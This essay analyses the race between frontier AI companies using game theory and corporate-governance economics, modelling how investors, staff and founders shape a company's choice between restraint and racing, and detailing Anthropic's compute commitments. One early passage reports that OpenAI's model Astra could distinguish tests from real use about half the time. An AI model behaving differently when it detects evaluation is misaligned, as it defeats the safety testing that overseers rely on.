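# Investors, employees and founders: who sets the payoffs of a frontier AI company

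## The race between AI companies as a game, and the people inside each company

A frontier AI company trains and sells the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. In the United States the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies compete for customers, capital and a small pool of researchers, and having a better model makes all three easier to attract. Several of their leaders also believe that the technology could cause a catastrophe, for example if AI systems escape human control. Economists, philosophers and journalists have used game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to explain why companies whose leaders believe this keep building. Most of this work treats a company as one player with one set of aims. But a real company depends on investors who fund it, employees who can leave and founders who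 often hold the decisive votes, and these people do not all want the same thing.

### Restraint and racing

Restraint means delaying, limiting or forgoing the training or release of a more capable AI system for the sake of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had delayed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues what its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race whose American front-runners are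 rarely more than a few months apart. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one.

Racing means training and releasing as fast as the company can. OpenAI's release of its model Astra in 2026 comes close. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the researchers who ran the safety tests found Astra could tell a test from real use about half the time, so its good behaviour in the tests proved little. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Yet OpenAI had also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. One company can race and pause within a few months, so the words describe single decisions better than they describe companies.

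### The two-by-two game

Suppose there are only two companies, and each must either restrain itself or race. There are four possible outcomes, and a company's payoff from each is a number for how much it values that outcome. The table gives the payoffs of the company that chooses the row.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | R | S |
| **Company races** | T | P |

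The letters stand for the traditional names: reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. What matters is their order.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. A company does better to race whether its rival restrains (T > R) or races (P > S). Both companies therefore race and get P, although both would have preferred R, the payoff when both restrain.

In an assurance game, often called a stag hunt, R > T and P > S. A company will still race if it expects its rival to race, but it will restrain itself if it expects its rival to do the same, because it has nothing to gain by racing alone. Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both stable, since neither company can do better by changing course alone.

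The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it knew its rival would hold back, so something has to change the payoffs, such as a law with penalties. In an assurance game, confidence that the rival will hold back can be enough to keep a company from racing, provided it exceeds the trust threshold (p*), so the practical task is to give each side good evidence of what the other is doing.

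Which game the companies are in depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows this with a small model of the choice between building superintelligence and pausing. Let W be the value of winning the race with a system that stays under control; losing to such a system is worth −W. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control, and D, a negative number, the value of that catastrophe to everybody. If neither company builds, each gets R = 0. A company that builds alone gets T = (1 − q)W + qD, and its rival gets S = −(1 − q)W + qD. If both build, each wins half the time, so the gains and losses cancel and each gets P = qD. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when T falls below zero, which happens when q exceeds W / (W + |D|).

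Take W as 1 and D as −9, a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good:

| Chance of losing control (q) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Assurance game |

The crossover is at 10%. It moves to 1% if the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and to 50% if the two are equal in size. The essay responds to Hunter Ash, a commentator who claimed that mutual restraint could hold only if the probability of doom were "well north of 50%". On this arithmetic, his claim holds only for someone who considers catastrophe no worse than winning is good.

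The model is crude, and its result depends on the ratio between W and D. One reader commented under the essay that a person who expects advanced AI to save him from ageing and death may put a very high value on getting it soon. Two people in the same company who agree on the danger could therefore have different payoffs.

### How others have described the race

People usually describe the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everybody may be safer if all slow down together, while any company that slows alone risks defeat. That reasoning fits both games. It establishes that R beats P and that P beats S, but not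 whether a company would keep racing if it knew that its rival had stopped. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws and disputes the payoff matrix that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, in which racing is the best move whatever the other side does. It argues that racing may not benefit even the racer once the risks created by haste are counted.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how competition pushes AI companies to cut safety work. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators punish unsafe products. These forces are weaker for AI, because customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Companies also gain from being first. When one company trims its safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place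 and worsens everyone else's, so the others trim theirs to recover. At the end of this race to the bottom, the companies stand roughly where they would have stood anyway, but their systems are more dangerous.

Askell and her colleagues then ask when cooperation would be rational. In the letters used above, a company should restrain if

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P,

where p is the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. No value of p satisfies this in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game a high enough p does. Five things help: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from joint restraint (R), a smaller loss from restraining alone (a less painful S), a smaller gain from exploiting a rival's restraint (T), and a worse joint race (P). The drug industry, in their view, avoids a race to the bottom largely because regulation, liability and the market make safety failures costly to the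 company that causes them. Repeated dealings help as well, since a company that exploits its rival today can expect retaliation tomorrow. They are frank about what they assume. Arriving first must bring at least a moderate advantage, which is not true of every market, and real cooperation comes in degrees.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) formally model how firms trade off speed against safety as they race to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe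 rises. Achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for firms when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though the expected payoff is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

If a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all may end up better off, a result that fits poorly with the simple prisoner's dilemma. How much they would slow is uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that share the danger and compete for the prize, and finds that when a single company slows down, its rivals slow down by less. In his illustrative case, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming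 research to AI that outdoes top human experts, compared with 69 months under a common rule. He takes the 18 months from a published scenario and sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose that speed, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms continuously adjust their speed and react to each other, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors have them decide once. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing can last. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual pacing can last, much as in an assurance game, and at high risk only mutual pacing can. In this model, secrecy works against restraint because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026),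 shows that competition can also delay releases, since a firm may hold back a product to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense.

All these models give each company one payoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it is discounted profit, and disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses. Askell and her colleagues concede that companies are "run by, invested in, and composed of humans" who care about the effects of their products. They still assume pure profit-seeking, as a kind of worst case, because they expect other motives to favour responsible development and rarely to oppose it. That expectation is open to doubt, because those other motives include ambition, rivalry and the wish to be the person who builds the technology, which could work against responsible development.

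### Who has power over the decision

Economists call someone who delegates a decision a principal, and the person who makes it on their behalf, with interests and information of their own, an agent. Shareholders delegate the oversight of a company to directors, directors delegate its management to a chief executive, and the chief executive relies on the people who train and test the models. At each step the agent usually knows more than the principal. For example, a research manager learns about a bad safety test result before any director does, and may have reasons to describe it favorably.

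The main groups differ in what they stand to gain and in how they can make themselves felt:

| Group | What they stand to gain or lose | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | The value of their stake | Vote, if their shares carry votes; withhold new money; sell; sue |
| Founders | Wealth in shares, control, reputation, the purpose for which they started the company | Vote, often with special rights; set the company's direction; leave and start a rival |
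| Executives | Pay, position, professional standing | Decide on training and release; control what the board hears; resign |
| Directors | Reputation, legal exposure, sometimes shares | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive; approve or refuse large commitments |
| Other staff | Salary and shares, interesting work, a clear conscience | Leave; refuse a task; petition; speak to the press or to regulators |

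One person can belong to several groups. A founder, for example, may also be chief executive, a director and a large shareholder. Everyone in the table also has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, because it would harm them too.

These powers can push a company towards racing or towards caution. Rodriguez writes that every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic gave a similar warning in its prospectus before its shares began trading in November 2026, saying that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But recruits can also reward caution. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei recalls asking new staff who had joined because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they had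 turned down, which then became much more interested in the practice. The commentary reasonably adds that candidates who want the job may name whatever practice they think Anthropic likes to hear about.

Directors who favour a joint slowdown with competitors would also have to find a lawful way to agree on it. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that such an agreement could count as an unlawful restriction of output under American antitrust law, and that it raises questions about directors' fiduciary duties, their legal obligations to the company and its shareholders.

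On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for shared limits or common rules, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. It also reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to win rules that only giants can afford. Even if sincere, a leader's call for rules that bind everyone shows only that the leader prefers joint restraint to a joint race, a preference that leaders have in both games.

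Suppose, though, that the leaders mean more than this, and that each would hold back if sure that the other would. Their investors, and employees whose savings are in the company's shares, may still rank T above R, while other employees want to stop training altogether. The company's choice then depends on how much each group counts in the decision (its control weight). If the leaders of two companies prefer joint restraint, can the companies still act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma?

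## Whether a company has a single set of preferences

A company may not act on its leaders' preferences if other people have enough power over the decision. Models of the AI race rarely allow for this. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company is one player, who picks a safe or an unsafe move in every round and competes for a prize of 100. Unsafe moves add to the risk that the winner forfeits everything, and from the fifth round onwards each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The player has no investors to satisfy and no staff who might leave. Economists have a good reason for treating a company as a single player, but it holds only under conditions that frontier AI companies do not meet.

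### When shareholders agree

In 1930 the American economist Irving Fisher explained how shareholders with different needs can want the same thing from a company. Suppose two people each own half of a company that can spend $100 today on a project returning $121 in a year, and the interest rate is 10%. The return is worth $110 today, so the project adds $10 to the company's value. One owner is saving for old age and likes the project. The other wants to spend now, but he also likes it because he can put in his $50, borrow $55 against his half of the return, and have $5 more to spend today. A manager therefore doesn't need to know which owner is patient. She can maximise the company's market value and let the owners arrange their own spending. Economists call this result Fisher separation.

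A company's owners share one goal, maximising profit, if they can buy and sell claims on every future outcome that matters to them (complete markets), the company is too small to move prices (perfect competition), and its business does no harm that they mind. *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (Hart, 1979) reports this unanimity under complete markets and perfect competition, and extends it to incomplete markets, provided that each company is negligible relative to the whole economy.

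A frontier AI company has only a few rivals, and its founders often expect its products to change wages and prices everywhere. It would also need markets that do not exist, such as one for contracts that pay out after people have lost control of AI systems.

*Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025) surveys fifty years of work on what happens when markets for some risks are missing. Shareholders still agree about the value of anything they could reproduce with assets already on sale. For everything else, there is no market price to settle their disagreements, so "maximise profit" is not a well-defined instruction. For example, one shareholder may believe that shares in the first company to build AGI would be worth almost everything, while another believes that shares would matter little once AGI exists. Both want to maximise the company's value, but they can disagree about whether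 a six-month pause would raise or lower it.

Owners who disagree may still reach a settlement if they can compensate each other. In 1974 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed adding up the owners' own valuations of each plan, weighted by their shares, and choosing the plan with the highest total. Suppose one shareholder owns 60% of a company and thinks a pause would cut its value by $10 billion, while another owns 40% and thinks a pause would raise it by $20 billion. The first expects to lose $6 billion and the second to gain $8 billion. Under Drèze's rule the company would pause, because the expected gain exceeds the expected loss by $2 billion, and the smaller owner could pay the larger one enough to accept it. Zierhut and Hara show that when a plan satisfies this rule, no further change, even with side payments, would make every shareholder better off.

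So a divided group of owners can behave like one player, but only after someone has weighed their interests against each other. The rule covers only owners. Zierhut and Hara leave out managers with interests of their own, and they distinguish what shareholders agree on from what is good for society, where most people hold no shares.

### Profit that comes with harm

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, because the owners can spend it on good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this for charity. If a company gives away $60, its shareholders could have given the same $60. But they think the argument fails when profit and harm come from the same act, as when a supermarket chain sells high-capacity gun magazines.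 A shareholder who worries about mass shootings may achieve less by spending her dividend on gun control than the company would by not selling the magazines. Shareholders of an AI company are in a similar position, since they can't use their dividends to restore the safety lost in a hurried release.

Hart and Zingales compare a clean choice with a dirty one that earns more but does damage d to other people. A shareholder gives that damage a weight λ between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean choice if

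clean profit > dirty profit − λd.

Suppose the clean choice earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 but does $60 of damage. The shareholder then votes clean only if λ, the weight they put on the damage, is above 5/6. Two owners with weights of 0.9 and 0.5 would vote differently, although they agree on every fact about the business.

Even a single shareholder may not have consistent preferences. Hart and Zingales assume that people count the harm only when they feel responsible for the decision. Someone who would vote for the clean choice may therefore pay full price for shares in a dirty company. She may also sell to a bidder who plans to make a clean company dirty. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it stays clean and $150 million if it turns dirty. A bidder offers $120 million and announces that anyone who holds out will later get a price based on $110 million. Her stake is too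 small to stop the bid, so she takes the better price, and the other shareholders do the same. The bid succeeds even if most of them would have voted against it.

No bidder gains from doing the reverse, because he would pay $150 million for a company and reduce its value to $100 million. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency "amoral drift", and add that American takeover law and companies' own defences have weakened it.

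Some evidence supports the assumption about responsibility, but it comes from far outside the stock market. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew that a fundraiser might call. If investors in AI companies behave similarly, the same person could push a company towards restraint when someone asks for her vote and towards racing when someone offers to buy her shares. The comparison with pollution is limited because the damage in the model falls on other people, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the shareholders. Even a selfish owner therefore has a reason to be careful, but an owner with a small stake has almost no influence over the outcome.

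Competition complicates the choice further. A clean company may lose its market to a dirty rival with lower costs, which then does the damage anyway. The clean company's shareholders could instead choose the dirty method, make money and perhaps do less harm than the rival would have done. An AI developer uses similar reasoning when it says that a more careless developer would otherwise take the lead. Hart and Zingales leave the problem open, including whether it is morally acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway.

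Competition need not drive out good behaviour. Suppose each unit costs $6 to make by a dirty method and $8 by a clean one. At a price of $10, a company that uses the clean method gives up $2 of profit a unit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean method loses money, so a company that refuses to use the dirty one would do better to close. Its shareholders then give up only $1 a unit. Diversified shareholders may accept that, but founders and staff probably will not, because the company's survival can matter more to them than its profit.

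Some shareholders do act on such concerns. Hart and Zingales observe in a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, that shareholders sometimes press companies to do things that may reduce market value, which is hard to explain if shareholders care only about market value.

### The company as a coalition

Shareholders are only one of the groups with power over a company. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, wrote that economists before the 1970s had mostly overlooked the others. Economic theory treated the firm as a "black box" that maximised profit, they complained, and nobody had explained how people with conflicting aims produced that result. They described a company as a legal fiction, an artificial person that can own property and sign contracts, which connects many agreements with shareholders, lenders, staff, suppliers and customers. What the company does results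 from all this bargaining, much as the price of wheat results from many trades. People don't think of the wheat market as having preferences, and Jensen and Meckling thought it seriously misleading to ask what the objective of a firm should be.

Contracts reduce the conflict between owners and managers but don't remove it. Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of the remaining conflict into three parts. Owners pay to monitor managers, managers pay to bind themselves so that owners will trust them, and managers still make some decisions that the owners would not have made. In an AI company, an outside audit of safety tests would be monitoring. A manager would bind himself by promising to forfeit a bonus after a breach of the safety rules. The third part would include the loss from a release that the owners would have stopped if they had seen the test results.

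Gindis's *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* shows that this definition of the firm was a response to American social and political debates of the early and mid-1970s. Its origin does not make it wrong, but the comparison with the wheat market omits the fact that some people in a company have the authority to stop a training run, whereas nobody in a wheat market can order farmers to stop planting.

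Richard Cyert and James March held in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not", as Gibbons (2019) recalls in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*. They saw a company as a coalition whose members never settle all their differences. A manager keeps the members together with side payments, which may be money or authority but are often promises about what the organisation will do. In Gibbons's example, a business school dean wins over a majority of the professors by promising to build up their fields at the expense of others. The promise both rewards the dean's supporters and changes what the school teaches.

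A chief executive who promises a safety team a fixed share of the company's computing power would be doing the same thing. The promise gives the team a reason to stay but leaves less computing power for training the next model. On this view the company's goals result from the bargaining, so an analyst cannot specify them without studying it. The bargaining also affects what the leaders know. Cyert and March expected people to slant the information they pass on, and their listeners to allow for the slant. A chief executive who is told that a model is probably safe has to consider whether the person saying so would lose from a delay.

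Gibbons also cites an older rule from Chester Barnard, who wrote in 1938 that executives in good organisations do not issue orders that people cannot or will not follow. Most economic models since then have assumed that the boss's decisions are carried out. Under Barnard's rule, a leader who wants to pause or to race must ask whether the researchers would go along. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend more time and energy on managing their own coalition than on dealing with the outside world.

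### Rankings that go round in a circle

A coalition may have no consistent ranking at all, even when each of its members has one. Suppose an AI company can race, slow down or pause, and that three groups rank these options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Race | Slow down | Pause |
| Staff | Slow down | Pause | Race |
| Founders | Pause | Race | Slow down |

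Each ranking makes sense. Investors want growth with as little delay as possible. Staff want more time for safety work but would rather not stop. The founders think that only a real pause would improve safety much, and that a half-measure would lose the company its lead for little gain.

If the groups vote on two options at a time, with one vote per group, racing beats slowing down because investors and founders prefer it. Slowing down beats a pause, with the votes of investors and staff. But a pause beats racing, with the votes of staff and founders. Whichever option the company chooses, a majority of the groups would prefer another. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

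The person who sets the agenda can then decide the result, because the option that enters last always wins. If the groups first choose between racing and slowing down, and then compare the winner with a pause, they end up with a pause. If they first choose between slowing down and a pause, and then compare the winner with racing, they end up racing.

The example proves that a company can have inconsistent preferences even when each group within it is consistent. It does not prove that AI companies do, because they do not decide by majority vote among investors, staff and founders. A founder with full control would follow her own ranking. The cycle also depends on the founders' dislike of compromise. If they ranked slowing down above racing, slowing down would beat both alternatives and the cycle would disappear. An outsider cannot infer a cycle from changes of course either. OpenAI paused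 its largest training run and released Astra within a few months, but one person with steady preferences might do both in response to new information.

Hart and Zingales recommend that shareholders vote on the broad lines of company policy. But they say they cannot rule out that maximising market value is the best workable aim if shareholders' social preferences differ too much.

### Leaders and investors in one set of payoffs

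With only two options, restraint and racing, no cycle can arise. It is then possible to ask how much power the investors need before a company stops behaving as its leaders would like. The payoffs below are invented for the purpose:

| | R (both restrain) | T (only this company races) | P (both race) | S (only the rival races) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Investors** | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

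These payoffs put the leaders in an assurance game and the investors in a prisoner's dilemma, although both groups prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

Let w be the investors' control weight, and let the leaders have the rest, 1 − w. The company's effective payoffs, meaning those that would explain what it does, are then weighted averages. For example, R = 10(1 − w) + 8w = 10 − 2w, and in the same way T = 6 + 6w, P = 3 + w and S = 1 − w. Two differences determine the game:

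R − T = 4 − 8w

P − S = 2 + 2w

The first is the advantage of restraint when the rival restrains, and the second is the advantage of racing when the rival races. When w exceeds 0.5, R − T is negative and the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. The company would then break a joint pause, even though its leaders would keep to it if the choice were theirs alone.

The investors' influence matters well below that point. Collecting the terms in Askell and her colleagues' condition for restraint, where p is the probability that the rival will restrain, gives p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S), so in an assurance game p must exceed the trust threshold

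p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

In this example that comes to (1 + w) / (3(1 − w)).

| Investors' weight (w) | R − T | P − S | Trust threshold (p*) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | Assurance game |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.56 | Assurance game |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.78 | Assurance game |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 3.2 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |

Leaders with full control would hold back if they put the chance of the rival doing the same at just over 33% or higher. With a quarter of the weight on investors, that threshold rises to 56%, and with two-fifths it rises to 78%. The threshold climbs faster as the weight grows because investors both reduce the advantage of joint restraint and increase the fear of restraining alone.

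A chief executive who believes that her rival is 60% likely to hold back would hold back too if the decision were hers alone. Her company still does so when the investors' weight, w, is 0.25, but it races once w passes about 0.29. She meant what she said about safety, and the race was not a prisoner's dilemma all along, though an outsider might conclude otherwise on either point.

The rival's chief executive has the same difficulty, because to estimate p he has to judge her company as well as her. If her investors have a weight of 0.6, he can't rely much on her promise to hold back, even if it is sincere, because the company will race however much she trusts him. Meetings between leaders can therefore build personal trust without raising p very much.

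Weights can also push towards restraint. If the investors' place is taken by staff with payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 3 and S = 2, those staff would gain little from racing alone and would not mind much if the company fell behind. At a weight of 0.25, they lower the threshold from 0.33 to 0.26.

### What the weights leave out

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the payoffs of any real group of investors or leaders on such a scale. A different assumption about the investors can change the result a lot. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs for a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Game theorists call this order Deadlock, and both players do better when both race (P) than when both hold back (R). Over the whole game, the risk of disaster can reverse this. Two players who always choose the safe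 move expect 59 points each, while two who never choose it expect 68 points each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, which is less than 59 once the risk passes about 13%.

Investors who put the danger below such a level may see nothing to gain from a joint slowdown. If the investors in the example had payoffs of T = 12, P = 8, R = 4 and S = 0, the company would enter a prisoner's dilemma when their weight reached one third instead of one half. Above a weight of about 0.64, the company would prefer a joint race to a joint slowdown, so even a binding treaty would not appeal to it.

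A weighted average also needs a common scale. Multiplying all the investors' payoffs by ten leaves their ranking unchanged, but the company then enters the prisoner's dilemma at a weight of 0.09. The weight therefore means nothing until someone fixes the units. One possible scale is money, which Drèze's rule uses by measuring how much each group would pay to have one outcome instead of another. But a rich investor can outbid a junior researcher for something the researcher cares about more, so this scale favours people with more money.

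Some kinds of power, such as a veto, do not work like weights. If the company can restrain only when leaders and investors both agree, the investors in the first example will always block restraint, because racing is better for them whatever the rival does. The company then races at every level of trust, whether they own 90% of it or 10%. If the leaders could instead veto racing, the company would restrain whenever p was above 0.33. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which option goes ahead when people cannot agree. The legal duties of directors, as well as shares and votes, help determine that.

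A threat to leave works differently again, by changing the payoff from an option. Suppose the leaders have complete control, but investors will withhold money from a company that restrains, which lowers the leaders' payoff by c points on the scale above. R falls to 10 − c and S to 1 − c, so the trust threshold becomes (2 + c) / 6. If c is 2, the threshold doubles from 0.33 to 0.67. If c is more than 4, the company is in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the investors have no formal say. Staff can also threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's did when its board dismissed the chief executive in 2023. Such a threat may leave no record, because a leader who expects people to leave may drop the plan before anyone resigns.

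### Whether one player is good enough

Someone could accept all of this and still defend the simpler model. Whatever the disagreements inside it, the company either trains the next system or does not. If its internal balance of power is stable, a fixed set of effective payoffs describes its choices as well as one person's preferences would. A forecaster who wants only to predict the company's next move does not need to know whose payoffs they are. The models of Fudenberg and Koh or of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues then remain usable, with the payoffs interpreted as the outcome of bargaining within the company. This is a good defence for short-term prediction, and a model with fewer parts is easier to test.

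An analyst who takes the payoffs from profits, as Fudenberg and Koh do, gives investors all the weight, while one who takes them from chief executives' speeches gives investors none. In the example, the first method predicts a race at any level of trust and the second predicts restraint when trust is above 33%, but a company with an investor weight of 0.4 fits neither prediction. An analyst could instead infer the payoffs from the company's past behavior, but only until power within the company shifts. A funding round, a new class of shares or a founder's departure can change the company's choice even if nobody in it has changed their mind.

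The simpler model is least useful to someone who wants to change what companies do. Suppose a company thinks its rival is 30% likely to hold back, and it races. Racing is consistent with every investor weight in the table above, so the company's behaviour doesn't show who is in charge. Suppose inspections of both companies then raise its confidence to 60%. If the leaders have full control, the company stops racing. With an investor weight of 0.4, it continues, because it needs 78% confidence to stop, and at 0.6 no amount of inspection would be enough. Cutting the investors' weight from 0.4 to 0.2 would lower the threshold to 50%, so the same inspections would then be enough to stop the company racing.

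## How investors raise the cost of slowing down

Investors rarely tell an AI company how fast to train its next model, but they push it to move quickly when they value it at a price that only fast growth can justify. The company then commits to years of spending on computing power (compute), which it can pay for only with higher revenue or new money from investors, and a delay threatens both. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, which describes its business and risks ahead of a public share sale, has figures that illustrate these steps.

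### From a valuation to a bill

At the end of its first day on the Nasdaq, 19 November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay that much for a company that made a profit of $127 billion every year. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year, and it was running a small operating loss, so the buyers were paying for growth that had not happened yet.

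Anthropic needs compute to grow, and it has bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It has to turn customers away if it orders too little and pay for idle chips if it orders too much. The company told investors that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute" (quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*), and it based its orders on that forecast.

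Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to the version of its prospectus filed on 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027 and that much of the rest extends through 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half is due by the end of 2030, and also counts another $150 billion to $175 billion of deals without fixed dollar amounts.

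Earlier reports gave much lower totals, partly because Anthropic was still signing contracts and partly because reporters counted different things. The $518 billion that CNA reported in September came from a confidential draft and covered six partners. *Fortune*'s figure of $542 billion to $567 billion, cited in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, adds $417 billion of agreements to capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic blacked out the total in the first public version of its filing, on 26 October, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. Tom's Hardware got roughly $800 billion and MarketWatch got $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that MarketWatch's sum mixes fixed commitments with spending that may never happen. A week after the first public version,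 Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion, reported in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. On 10 November it raised this to $900.9 billion, which is the best figure to use because it is the company's own and the most recent.

If half of the money Anthropic has committed is due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first year, it will owe about $117 billion a year, before salaries, for the remaining three and a quarter years. That is about 70% more than its current revenue, so Anthropic has to grow or raise new money to meet these commitments.

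Anthropic's losses look worse than they are. In the first nine months of 2026 it reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, but $94.3 billion of the loss was an accounting charge for convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The charge arose because the notes became more valuable as the company did. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur quoted in Observer, calculates that 4% more revenue would have eliminated the operating loss, which implies a loss of about $1.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year.

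Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash at the end of September, counting unused bank credit, and about $230 billion after the listing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). A delay of a few months would not bankrupt it, but a longer delay, or one that triggered the penalties in its contracts, could endanger the company.

### What the contracts do during a delay

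Anthropic would still have to pay most of its compute bills if it slowed down. About 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. In its agreement with Google, for example, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than it promised. The main exception was a set of contracts with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice. A company that could cancel all its compute contracts on such short notice could slow down much more cheaply, but it would probably pay more for the compute.

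Some contracts also raise a company's borrowing costs if it misses revenue targets. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The higher rate applies when Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

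Interest on these notes is added to the debt every quarter, so a $10 billion note would grow to $10.93 billion in a year at 9% and $11.36 billion at 13%. If Broadcom converted $1 billion of debt at 85% of the market price, it would receive shares worth $1.18 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. These sums are small for a company worth over a trillion dollars, but they fall due when its revenue is already weak.

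A default would be far more serious. Anthropic warns that certain missed payments or broken terms could make a large part of its lease debt due at once and restrict its use of the $42 billion facility to pay it, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Rijo adds that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic has blacked out those targets, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it could delay before losing this money.

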